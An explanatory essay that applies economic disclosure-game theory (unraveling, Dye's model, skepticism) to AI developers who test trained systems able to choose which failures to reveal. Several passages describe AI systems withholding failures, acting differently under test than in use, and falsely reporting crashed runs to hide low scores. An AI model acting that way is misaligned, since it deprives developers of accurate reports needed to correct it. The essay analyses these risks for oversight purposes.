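# Verifiable disclosure games and what a developer can learn from a trained system that selects what to reveal

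## What a disclosure game is and how a trained system fits into one

A verifiable disclosure game is an economic model of communication in which one party has information that another party needs. The informed party can leave things out but cannot lie, because the other party can check whatever it is shown. The model goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and economists have since applied it to sellers and buyers, managers and investors, and prosecutors and judges. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who displays a chart of life-cycle costs on which one particular furnace comes out cheaper. The chart may be accurate, but the customer still has to wonder what other charts would show.

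People who train AI systems face a similar difficulty. A developer corrects the failures it sees. If the system has some influence over which failures those are, the developer has to work out what it can learn from a round of testing, especially one that finds no failures. The economics of disclosure has precise results about what a person can infer from silence and when that inference fails. Whether these results apply to a trained system depends on facts about such systems that the economics does not supply.

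### The parts of the game

Suppose a woman selling a house has paid for an inspection, and the buyer cannot see the report. She is the *sender* and the buyer is the *receiver*. Her *type* is everything she privately knows, including what the report contains. Her *message* is what she hands over: the whole report, some of its pages, or nothing. The buyer's *action* is the price he offers. The pages are *verifiable evidence* because she can withhold a page but cannot forge one, since the buyer can call the inspection firm. If she shows less than she could, economists call it *concealment*. If she has time to show only a few pages, choosing which ones to show is *selection*.

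*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) formalizes verifiability by defining a message as a set of possible states of the world and letting the sender send any set that contains the true state. A sender of type θ can therefore choose any message m with θ ∈ m. Suppose the house needs $20,000 of repairs. The seller can prove "exactly $20,000" or "between $10,000 and $40,000", or she can send the set of all possible costs, which amounts to saying nothing. She cannot send "under $15,000". The sender learns her type and picks a message, and then the receiver sees the message but not the type, and acts.

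*Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) uses about the simplest payoffs possible. The type is a number t, here the value of the house, and the action a is the price. The sender's payoff is a. The receiver's payoff is −(a − t)², so he does best by offering what he expects the house to be worth given what he has seen. The seller wants that expectation to be as high as possible, whatever the house's condition. Because all types of seller want the same thing, the buyer can tell them apart only through differences in what they can prove.

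An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which each side does the best it can given the other's strategy. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists four conditions. The sender's message must be her best one, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's action must be his best one, given his beliefs. His beliefs must be consistent with the evidence, so a buyer who has seen proof of a new roof cannot still believe the roof is old. His beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new information, applied to what he knows about how each type of sender behaves.

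The last condition matters most when the sender is silent. Suppose that houses are worth $300,000, $280,000 or $260,000, that the three kinds are equally common, and that every owner has a report. Before any message, the buyer expects a house to be worth $280,000. If only the owners of $300,000 houses show their reports, a buyer who still offers $280,000 to a silent owner is making a mistake, because the remaining houses are worth $270,000 on average. Lowering the estimate to $270,000 is a mild case of *skepticism*, the receiver's inference that missing evidence is unfavorable to the sender. The owner of a $280,000 house would then gain by showing the report, which starts *unraveling*, the chain of inferences by which each better type reveals itself until silence identifies the worst type.

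However, Bayes' rule applies only to messages that some type sends in equilibrium. When any other message arrives, the definition requires only that the buyer's beliefs respect what the message proves, so he may assume the worst that the proof allows.

### Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion

Economists have two other standard models of a sender who wants to influence a receiver, and it is easy to confuse them with disclosure.

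In *cheap talk*, every type of sender can send every message without penalty, so no message proves anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender can still convey some information if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants one that is 1/20 higher. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of three intervals contains the state, with the cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. The receiver would not believe a finer report, because the sender would exaggerate it upward. Our house seller cannot convey even this much by talking, because she wants the highest price whatever her house is like. Every owner would say whatever brought that price, so a buyer would learn nothing from the seller's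 words but could still learn from what she can prove.

*Bayesian persuasion* changes when the sender makes her choice. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses an investigation before he knows what it will find and must then report the result in full. The judge sees which investigation he chose. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A thorough investigation would yield 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It points to guilt for 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, so each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts them all. She understands how the investigation works and sees its full result, so the prosecutor's influence comes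 entirely from its design.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, fit all three models into one framework by varying whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender can commit in advance to a rule for sending them. In a disclosure game, the receiver can verify messages but the sender cannot commit, so the seller decides what to do with her report after reading it.

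### The developer as receiver

The papers above are about people and firms. The table applies their theory, part by part, to a developer and its trained system. This application is not a result of the theory. Here, a *failure mode* is a kind of input or situation in which the system does something its developer does not want.

| Part of the game | House sale | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Owner | Trained system |
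| Receiver | Buyer | Developer |
| Type | Condition of the house and contents of the report | The system's failure modes and the failing inputs it could supply |
| Verifiable evidence | Pages of the report | An input on which the developer can reproduce a failure |
| Message | Pages handed over, or none | Failing inputs that the system reports or exhibits, or none |
| Action | Price offered | Patching, further testing or deployment |

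A failing input is evidence because the developer can run it and see the failure, which is real even if the system failed on purpose. The system can influence what the developer finds when asked to review its own work, propose test cases or summarize the logs of a long task. It may also do so by behaving differently under test than in use.

A trained system fits this model imperfectly. A seller with a sound house has a good report to show, but a failing input is bad news about the system that supplies it, so a system with fewer failures has less to show. The developer also does not know the *evidence endowment*, the stock of failing inputs that the system could supply. The receiver in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) is in roughly this position, because she does not know how many experiments the sender can run and therefore cannot tell whether the sender disclosed everything.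 According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unraveling fails in several earlier models because the receiver has this kind of uncertainty and the sender cannot prove that she has no more evidence.

The disclosure game, with its house seller, seems a better starting point for a trained system than Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of a prosecutor and a judge. The system does resemble the prosecutor in one way: training fixes its weights before any test begins, so its disclosure rule is, in a sense, already chosen. But the judge observes the prosecutor's rule and can count on hearing the result. A developer usually cannot read a disclosure rule off the weights and has no guarantee that the rule excludes concealment, so the system's commitment to it is of little use to the developer.

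*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) assigns the roles differently, with AI providers as the informed side and their users having to guess at quality. The same company can hold both roles, since it may know more about a product than its customers do but less than it would like about how that product fails.

### Four premises

For the game to describe a developer and its system, four things have to be true, at least approximately:

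- **The system knows its failures.** Something in it distinguishes the inputs on which it fails from those on which it does not. Without that, it has no private information to withhold, and its silence says nothing about what remains hidden.
- **It has something like a preference over the developer's response.** Otherwise gaps in its reports are just gaps, with no tendency to fall where the bad news is.
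- **The developer can check its reports.** If not, the game is cheap talk.
- **The developer reacts to silence.** A buyer who pays the average price for any house without a report gives the owner of a bad house no reason to show him anything.

All four are empirical claims, and a system could satisfy some of them and not others.

The term most likely to mislead is "preference." Experimenters can specify a sender's preference directly. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) puts language models in the sender's role of a cheap-talk game, with a prompt that states the payoff formula and the size of the sender's bias. In ordinary training, nobody has to specify a preference. The word can mean only that training has favored outputs that reveal less over outputs that reveal more. This doesn't assume that the system has a plan or any awareness.

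Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, show how such a tilt could arise by accident. They trained small language models on arithmetic puzzles with a reward for correct answers only, neither rewarding nor penalising admissions of failure. This kind of training compares several attempts at one puzzle and makes the text of the worse attempts less likely. Admissions of failure occur in failed attempts, so the training pushes their probability down too. In all 517 relevant groups of attempts, this side effect worked against admitting failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, the rate of admission rose by 0.19 on average when the researchers shielded admissions from this effect.

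Across the 20 main training runs, the average rate of admission fell from 0.677 in the starting model to 0.628, but ten runs finished above the starting rate and ten below. This looks more like drift in a behavior that the reward for correct answers does not tightly constrain than like a constant push toward concealment. Feng and colleagues do not claim that stray blame explains the general level of admissions.

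Training had a stronger effect in work on persuasion, which is a different behavior but a useful comparison. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), two small models received explicit guidance on persuasion strategies, and their use of misaligned ones, such as distortion and coercion, fell by 6 percent in one model and 14 percent in the other. Further training that rewarded only the outcome quickly brought those strategies back. A model could identify the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning and still use them in its output. Training can also increase disclosure. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then confess them, and found that the models became more likely to confess hidden objectives under questioning.

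The classic results about silence depend on a sender who adjusts to the receiver she actually faces, and under this thin notion of preference, that is an additional assumption for a trained system. In the economic model, a more suspicious receiver can induce the sender to show more. A tendency fixed by training reflects the rewards of the training period. It need not change because the developer has since grown suspicious, unless the prompt or further training conveys the suspicion to the system.

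### The patching loop

Developers play the game repeatedly. In the *patching loop*, a developer observes failures, corrects the system for them and tests again. Suppose a system has 100 failure modes and testing reveals 60. The developer fixes those 60, repeats the tests and finds nothing. A system that started with only 60 failure modes, all visible, would produce the same test results. The two types are *pooling*, meaning that they send the same message and the developer cannot tell them apart. If the developer deploys because the test was clean, it releases 40 failure modes in one case and none in the other. A buyer's offer doesn't change the house, but a patch changes the sender. The developer corrects only the failures it observed, so whatever kept the others out of view remains. A patch that removes only the visible sign of a failure will look like a success on the next test. Accidental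 gaps in the test set are enough to cause all of this. If the system's outputs are also biased toward revealing less, the gaps are no longer accidental, and more tests of the same kind may not close them.

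## Theory: why silence can force full disclosure

The unraveling argument began in a debate about regulation. A law against fraud stops a seller from lying, but the owner of a bad product can still say nothing and hope buyers assume it is average. Some people concluded that a further law should require sellers to disclose. Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, examined the question for takeovers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended their result to a single seller whose product buyers cannot judge for themselves. He found that a seller who cannot lie will reveal everything if disclosure is free and buyers reason correctly, even when the seller has no competitors, repeat customers or reputation to protect.

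Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the box is empty. Grossman also considered products whose quality nobody can verify but whose breakdowns everybody can see. For these products, a warranty takes the place of proof, and buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than full coverage is trying to mislead them.

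Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to report everything.

### The proof on five qualities

Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects. We first assume that every seller stays silent, then check which sellers would do better by proving their quality.

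| Sellers still silent | Price after silence | Sellers who gain by proving their quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Silence now means quality 1. The seller of a 1 can prove it or keep quiet, and gets the same price either way.

The rows are steps of reasoning rather than events that happen in order, and a shorter proof skips them. If sellers of different qualities sent the same message in equilibrium, the buyer would pay the average quality of that group, which is lower than the quality of its best member. That seller would get more by proving her exact quality, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The argument works for any such group and any message, including vague ones like "at least 2".

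The short proof doesn't assume that all qualities are equally likely. Suppose 96 percent of products were 5s and the other four qualities made up 1 percent each. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 4.9, so only sellers of 5s would gain by disclosing at first. Once they had disclosed, the price for silent sellers would drop to 2.5 and the rest would follow.

### The general theorem and what it assumes

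In the general version, each type of sender can prove exactly what it is at no cost, and is strictly better off whenever the receiver thinks better of it. In every equilibrium, the receiver then acts as he would with full information. As Lipman points out, equilibria can still differ in what senders prove. A seller whose good is worth 4 might show "exactly 4" or "at least 4", but the price is 4 in both cases.

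The full-disclosure result holds as long as each type can either prove itself or say nothing. The argument compares a group's shared message with only one alternative, in which the group's best member fully proves its type. Vaguer messages give senders more ways to form groups, but every such group still breaks up because its best member gains by proving its type.

The full-disclosure result combines the claim that an equilibrium with full information exists and the claim that no other outcome is possible. Lipman shows that the first holds much more widely than the second. If senders can prove any true fact and care only about the receiver's action, the receiver can assume that each message comes from the type that is worst for the sender among those able to send it. Every sender then does best by proving her type. The second claim also requires that, in every group of types sending the same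 message, at least one strictly gains by sending a different one.

The five sellers show how much each assumption contributes:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge proof | Everyone shows proof of a 5, so proof means nothing and the price is 3 |
| Every type can prove its quality | If only the 5 lacks proof, the 1 and the 2 stay silent alongside it at a price of 2.67 |
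| The receiver knows that the sender has evidence | A low type can pass for a sender with nothing to show |
| The sender has room to show everything | Some items must be missing, so a missing item need not be a bad one |
| The receiver carries the reasoning through | A buyer who takes silence for average pays 3, and the 1 and the 2 keep quiet |
| Proof is free | Low types may find silence cheaper |
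| All types want the receiver to think them better | There may be no reading of silence that every type dislikes |
| A better opinion always pays | The 5 may have no reason to speak, so the chain never starts |

Many papers study uncertainty about what evidence the sender has and limits on how much the sender can show. Experimenters have also tested whether people carry the reasoning through. The last three assumptions concern payoffs.

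### When disclosure costs something

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) gave the sender a cost of disclosing, such as the expense of an audit or the harm from informing a competitor. In Verrecchia's model, low types do not find it worthwhile to present evidence, so unraveling stops partway (summarized in Dekel, 2016, *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design*).

How much sellers disclose depends on the cost of proof. If proof costs our five sellers 0.4 each, the owner of the 2 still prefers to pay, because she nets 1.6 instead of the 1.5 she would get by staying silent along with the owner of the 1. At a cost of 0.6, there are two equilibria. If the buyer expects only the owner of the 1 to stay silent, he pays 1 for a silent seller's product, so the owner of the 2 prefers to pay for proof and net 1.4. If he expects both to stay silent, he pays 1.5, so she stays silent. At a cost of 1.2,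 full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium, because proof would net her only 0.8, and even the most suspicious buyer would pay 1 for a silent seller's product.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, turn this comparison into a general condition. In their model, the lowest possible product value is zero, and the disclosure cost is random, may depend on the product's value, and is known only to the sender. An equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if the cost never exceeds the value. A cost equal to a tenth of the value always meets this condition. A fixed cost does not if values run continuously down to zero, because some products are then worth less than the cost of disclosing their value. Full disclosure by the five sellers survives a small fixed cost only because there is a gap between the values 1 and 2.

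The model includes older models as special cases. A disclosure cost that is always zero gives the unraveling theorem, and a fixed positive cost gives the models of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. A cost that is either zero or infinite gives the Dye model, in which some senders have no evidence.

An equilibrium with full disclosure may exist without being the most likely outcome. Bertomeu and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, an equilibrium with some withholding also exists, and a standard test for choosing between equilibria then always rejects full disclosure. Full disclosure fails this test if some group of senders could credibly propose a different reading of their silence. With five sellers and a disclosure cost of 0.6, the owners of the 1 and the 2 net 1 and 1.4 under full disclosure. Both would prefer that the buyer treat silence as "a 1 or a 2" and pay 1.5. No other seller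 would, since even the owner of a 3 already nets 2.4. Because only the sellers it describes would make this proposal, the buyer has reason to believe it.

However, a positive disclosure cost does not guarantee withholding, and Bertomeu and colleagues correct earlier writers who said that it does. Their counterexample uses values with a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common than under a normal curve. In the standard Laplace distribution, every type is at least 1 above the average of the types below it. If disclosure costs less than 1, the best silent type would always gain by disclosing, so no equilibrium with partial disclosure exists.

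They also fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether firms published earnings forecasts. Under a fixed cost, no manager would publish news below some threshold, yet many published forecasts are worse than analysts expected. The model can fit this pattern only if the cost varies widely, and the estimated cost has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 4.04 in units of standardized earnings. They assumed that costs are normally distributed, which implies that about a third are negative and that those firms gain from disclosure itself. A varying cost fits the data better than a fixed threshold would, but the estimated "cost" then includes anything that makes managers more or less willing to publish.

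For a trained system, the closest equivalent would be a training reward that falls whenever the system reports a failure, whatever the developer concludes from the report. Bertomeu and colleagues do not discuss this application of the theory. If it is right, a small penalty would mainly discourage disclosure by systems close to the worst quality, because they gain little from being told apart from the worst.

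### When senders want different things

Unraveling can still happen when senders disagree about the best action. If each of our five sellers wants the buyer's estimate to be exactly one point above the truth, the owner of a 4 wants an estimate of 5 and the owner of a 2 wants an estimate of 3. But the best member of any group still loses if the buyer assumes she is average, so she reveals herself.

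The argument for full disclosure can fail when no interpretation of silence is bad for every sender. Seidmann and Winter (1997) studied when full disclosure is an equilibrium in games with more general preferences. Ali and colleagues borrow their condition that every message must have a *worst-case type*. Every sender able to send the message must like being fully known at least as well as being mistaken for that type. When all senders want a high estimate, the worst-case type is the lowest type that could have sent the message.

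Ali and colleagues give an example without such a type. The sender's type is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the receiver has two actions. He wants to take the first for types below one half and the second for types above it. Low types get 0 from the first action and 1/2 from the second, so they want the receiver to believe they are high. High types get 1 from the first action and 1/2 from the second, so they want him to believe they are low. After silence, the receiver must take one of the two actions with probability at least one half. If it is the first, high types do better by staying silent than by revealing their type. If it is the second, low types do. No equilibrium comes close to full disclosure, because any response that deters one group from staying silent rewards the other group for it.

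A developer could face the same problem if weak systems gained from looking capable while capable ones gained from looking weak, for instance because the developer restricted capable systems more tightly. The developer then couldn't infer from an empty report whether a system was weak or capable.

### When the receiver has few actions

Suppose a developer's systems have quality 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the developer ships a system whenever its expected quality is at least 2.5. Suppose also that each system can prove its quality with results the developer can reproduce. If all five stay silent, the developer expects a quality of 3 and ships. The system of quality 5 would gain nothing by proving its quality, because the developer would ship it anyway, so the first step of unraveling never happens.

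There is also a fully revealing equilibrium. If the developer treats silence as a sign of quality 1 and refuses to ship, then systems of quality 3, 4 and 5 prove their quality, and the developer ships only those. Lipman shows that both equilibria exist in any accept-or-reject problem of this kind where the average type is good enough to accept. The developer does better in the revealing one. If shipping a system is worth its quality minus 2.5, the average gain is 0.9 in the revealing equilibrium and 0.5 in the silent one.

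Raising the bar above the average helps, but how much depends on what systems can prove. With a bar of 3.2, the developer no longer ships when every system stays silent. If each system can only prove its exact quality or say nothing, the developer ships just the 4 and the 5, as it would with full information. But if systems can also prove vaguer facts, which made no difference to the original theorem, the 2, 3, 4 and 5 can all show "at least 2". Their average is 3.5, so the developer ships all four.

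*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a sender can gain this way when the receiver has a finite number of actions. In the model, the sender can prove any true fact and always prefers a higher action, and the receiver's best action depends only on the expected state. Full information is the worst equilibrium for the sender. A strictly better equilibrium always exists, and every payoff between the two can also be reached in equilibrium.

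Their main example is a buyer who can purchase nothing, a product, or a bundle of the product and an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the product if expected quality is at least 1/2 and the bundle if it is at least 3/4. If the seller earns 0.5 from the product and 1 from the bundle, he averages 0.375 with full information, because each sells a quarter of the time. In his best equilibrium, he sends one message for qualities between 5/16 and 11/16, and the buyer takes the product. He sends another for qualities above 11/16 or between 1/4 and 5/16, and the buyer takes the bundle. His average profit rises to about 0.56.

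The second group is odd because it combines fairly poor products with the best ones and leaves out those in between. The seller adds just enough poor products to bring the group's average down to exactly 3/4, the lowest at which the buyer will still take the bundle. Shishkin and colleagues prove that in the seller's best equilibria, the buyer is always only barely willing to follow the recommendation, unless it is for the lowest action.

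Because the sender can prove his type, no type can get a lower action than full proof would bring. If the seller earned 0.6 from the product alone, he would like to sell only the product at some qualities above 3/4, but a seller with such a quality would prove it and sell the bundle instead. A sender who could commit to a disclosure rule in advance, like the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion, would not face this limit. Titova and Zhang had shown that the limit never binds when there are only two actions, so in this model a sender facing a ship-or-don't-ship decision can do as well as one with full commitment.

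### When the receiver takes the sender's whole gain

Ali and colleagues instead study receivers who can respond so precisely that disclosure is worth nothing to the sender. Their main example reverses the usual roles by making the buyer the sender. She can prove how much she values a good before a monopolist sets the price. If she proves that it is worth $5 to her, he charges $5. She would do at least as well if he were uncertain of her value, so no type of buyer strictly gains by leaving a group to prove her exact value.

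Consider a monopolist selling to five buyers, who value the good at $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. With no disclosure, he does best by charging everyone $3. He earns $9, the buyers gain $3 in total, and the two with the lowest values buy nothing. With full disclosure, he charges each buyer her exact value and earns $15. Other equilibria reveal only part of this information. In one, the buyers with values of $1 and $2 prove "at most $2", and the others prove "at least $3". He charges the first group $1, which earns him as much as charging them $2 would, and the second group $3, which is his best price for them. He earns $11 and the buyers gain $4. If a buyer sends any other message, he skeptically assumes the highest value consistent with it, so she can't get a lower price by deviating.

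The general result assumes that the sender never strictly gains from full revelation, every message has a worst-case type, and payoffs satisfy a continuity condition. Under these assumptions, Ali and colleagues prove that when types are spread over a continuous range, disclosure can come arbitrarily close to every pair of average payoffs that any way of informing the receiver could produce. Those ways include full disclosure, complete silence and many partial arrangements. They apply the result to insurance, where it bears on whether the law should let customers volunteer genetic test results. Depending on the equilibrium, that option could leave customers much better off or worse off than having no way to disclose.

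Something similar might happen between a developer and a trained system, though the paper does not discuss it. If the developer answers every reported failure with a patch that removes whatever the system gained from the behavior in training, then reporting never benefits the system. If the other two assumptions also hold, the developer could not infer from silence that the system had something bad to hide, because a system with little to hide would have no more reason to report than one with a lot to hide.

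The result requires many types, each of them rare. If half the buyers value a good at $1 and the other half at $3, the monopolist charges $3. An outside party who knew the values could group all the $1 buyers with half of the $3 buyers, and the monopolist would then be willing to charge that group $1. Disclosure cannot reproduce this grouping, because every $3 buyer would want to join it, and once they all had, the price would return to $3. Ali and colleagues show that the gap between what disclosure and an outside party can achieve shrinks toward zero as each type becomes less likely.

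## Theory: when the receiver does not know whether evidence exists

The unraveling argument depends on the buyer knowing that every seller has evidence. Dye (1985) dropped this assumption. In the Dye model, some senders have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. For example, an owner who never had an inspection cannot prove that no report exists, so an owner with a bad report can claim that she never had an inspection. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model for company managers and investors.

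*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that a seller who discloses nothing may have nothing to disclose, so buyers would be wrong to adopt Milgrom's extreme skepticism and assume the worst of her. But any allowance they make for sellers without information also benefits sellers who are hiding bad news.

### The cutoff

Let the quality of a house be a number v between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With probability p, the owner has a report that proves v. Otherwise she has no evidence and has to stay silent. The chance of having a report is the same for good and bad houses, so lacking one is not a sign of low quality. An owner with a report can show it or stay silent, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects.

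Call the price after silence x. An owner with a report shows it if v is above x and hides it if v is below x. The silent owners are then a mixture. Those without a report make up 1 − p of all owners, and their houses are worth 1/2 on average. Those hiding a report make up px of all owners, and their houses are worth x/2 on average. In equilibrium, the price has to equal the average for the whole silent group:

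x = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + px × x/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

Multiplying out gives px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is x = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p).

The share of all owners who stay silent, (1 − p) + px, simplifies to s. Owners without a report make up s² of all owners, so they make up s²/s = s of the silent ones. The chance that a silent owner is hiding a report is therefore 1 − s.

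| Chance that the owner has a report (p) | Cutoff and price after silence (x) | Share of owners who stay silent | Chance that a silent owner is hiding a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

Unraveling still begins in this model, but it stops before every owner with a report discloses. If p = 0.5 and everyone starts out silent, the price is 0.5. Owners who can prove more than 0.5 then disclose, and the price for the rest drops to 0.417. A few more owners disclose, and the price settles at 0.414. It falls no further because owners without reports always remain in the silent group, and their average quality of 1/2 keeps the price up.

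Owners who have no report get a lower price because other owners hide theirs. At p = 0.9, every house with no disclosed report sells for 0.24. Houses whose owners have no report are worth 0.5 on average, and houses whose owners are hiding one are worth 0.12 on average.

Disclosure becomes full as p approaches 1, but only slowly. Near the limit, the cutoff is roughly √(1 − p), so the share of owners without reports must fall by three quarters to halve the cutoff. When just 1 percent of owners lack a report, 9 percent of those who have one still hide it. That figure falls to 1 percent only when about one owner in 10,000 lacks a report. The unraveling theorem, which is exact when the receiver is certain that the sender has evidence, can therefore be a poor guide when he is only confident of it.

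Some tasks given to a trained system come close to these assumptions. Suppose a developer asks a system to run a test suite on itself and hand over the log, which the developer can verify, and that one run in ten crashes and leaves no log. A system that benefits from a high estimate of its score could hide a low score by claiming that the run crashed. If scores are uniformly distributed and the system responds to the developer's beliefs as the owner responds to the buyer's, the system will report a crash in 32 percent of runs, and about two-thirds of those reports will be false. These figures come from applying the model, not from observing real systems. They also do not apply to reports of individual failing inputs, because a failing input is always bad news, while a log can show a good result.

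Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can recognize past withholding when they learn bad news on their own and managers then disclose that things are not as bad as feared. In the uniform model with p = 0.5, if a buyer facing a silent owner learns from a neighbor that the house is worth less than 0.5, the price after silence falls from 0.414 to 0.207. An owner whose report proves a value of 0.3 had been hiding it and now gains by showing it. If the report is dated, the buyer can tell that she had it all along.

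Investors may also find out whether a firm has received information without learning what it is. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* showed that the cutoff for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

### A receiver who underestimates the sender

The calculation so far assumes that the buyer knows p. Suppose instead that 90 percent of owners have reports but the buyer believes that only half do, and that owners know what he believes. He pays 0.414 for a silent owner's house, so every owner with a report below 0.414 hides it. The silent group then consists of the 10 percent of owners without reports and another 37 percent who are hiding one. Their houses are worth about 0.269 on average:

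(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.373 × 0.207) / 0.473 ≈ 0.269

The buyer overpays by more than half when owners stay silent, because he thinks 29 percent of silent owners are hiding a report when 79 percent are. His mistake also leads owners with reports between 0.240 and 0.414 to hide them, though they would have shown them to a buyer who knew the true p. His average squared error over all houses rises from 0.019 to 0.030.

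A buyer who deals with many owners can notice that his estimate of p is wrong. He expects 71 percent of them to stay silent, and only 47 percent do. This is a sign that more owners have reports than he thought, though he might misread it as reassurance because more of them are disclosing than he expected. If he knows the rest of the model, he can calculate the true value of p from the 47 percent. A developer can make a similar estimate only if it has many comparable cases, such as repeated runs in which a log should exist, because one instance of a system reporting nothing is very little evidence.

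If the buyer makes the opposite mistake and believes that 90 percent of owners have reports when only half do, he pays 0.240 for silent owners' houses that are worth 0.426 on average. He sees more reports than a buyer with the correct belief would, because only owners with reports below 0.240 hide them, but he badly underpays owners who have no report.

A developer could misjudge whether a trained system can recognize its own failures. If the developer wrongly assumes that it cannot, they will underestimate the chance that the system is withholding failures when it reports none. Assuming self-knowledge that the system lacks will lead the developer to mistake ignorance for concealment.

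### What it means to expect more evidence

In the Dye model, the receiver's expectation about the sender's evidence is a single number. When a prosecutor may have DNA evidence, a witness, both or neither, it is less obvious what it means for a juror to expect more evidence. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, gives a definition that covers such cases and proves that it captures exactly the beliefs that make a receiver more skeptical.

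He begins with a *disclosure order* on types. Type t ranks above type t′ if t can present itself as t′ by withholding evidence. A prosecutor with DNA evidence ranks above one with no evidence, because the first can withhold the DNA result. The order is partial. A prosecutor who has only a witness and one who has only DNA evidence cannot pass for each other, so neither ranks above the other. A type's rank does not indicate how favorable its evidence is.

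Now take two beliefs that a receiver might hold about the sender's type, f and g. Belief f has *more evidence* than belief g if, for every pair of types in which t can pass for t′,

f(t) × g(t′) ≥ f(t′) × g(t).

When these probabilities are positive, the odds of t against t′ are at least as high under f as under g. A type that can imitate another is therefore at least as likely, relative to the type it imitates, under f as under g. In the Dye model, this only requires that the odds of having each possible report, against having none, are at least as high under f as under g. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies all those odds by nine.

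Rappoport proves that if belief f has more evidence than belief g, then for every type of sender, a receiver who holds f takes an action no higher than one who holds g. The sender must always want a higher action, and the receiver's payoff must be smooth and have a single best action for every belief. Under these conditions, the result holds for any receiver preferences, including any view of which evidence is good. The converse also holds if f and g give positive probability to the same types. If f leads to actions no higher than g does, for every type and every such receiver, then f has more evidence than g.

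The theorem concerns the effect of a juror's skepticism, meaning his belief that the prosecutor could have shown more. This differs from pessimism, since a juror who thinks the defendant is probably innocent will be hard to convince whatever he believes about the prosecutor's files. Rappoport connects skepticism to what criminologists call the "CSI effect", citing a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

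### The two witnesses

Rappoport illustrates the theorem with a crime committed sometime between 8 and 11 in the morning. Witness A was at the scene around 8. She may have seen the defendant commit the crime, she may not have seen it, or she may give no usable statement. As in the Dye model, the prosecutor shows a statement that helps him and hides one that hurts him, so a juror who hears nothing infers that A gave either no usable statement or a harmful one. If the juror now thinks A probably did give a usable statement, he considers a harmful one more likely, and hearing nothing leaves him less convinced of the defendant's guilt.

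The result is less obvious with a second witness. Witness B was at the scene around 11, and investigators can look for her only if A has given a statement. If both say that they saw the crime, they contradict each other about the time and the case collapses. Rappoport scores the strength of the case as 0.5 with no evidence, 0.6 with an identification by A alone, and 0 with identifications by both. There are four other possible types, and the juror initially considers all seven equally likely.

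In equilibrium, a prosecutor who has only A's identification stays silent, even though that identification alone is worth more (0.6) than no evidence (0.5). If he showed it, a prosecutor with both identifications would also show only A's, and the juror's estimate would be (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. If he stays silent, the juror cannot distinguish him from prosecutors who have no identifications or both, and the estimate is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.367.

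Suppose the juror now decides that the no-evidence case is half as likely as each of the other six. Part of this shift helps the prosecutor, because it moves probability from no evidence, worth 0.5, to a single identification, worth 0.6. But under the definition of more evidence, the single identification can become more likely relative to the no-evidence case only if the double identification does so by at least as much. Within the silent group, the shares are now 20, 40 and 40 percent, and the estimate falls to 0.34.

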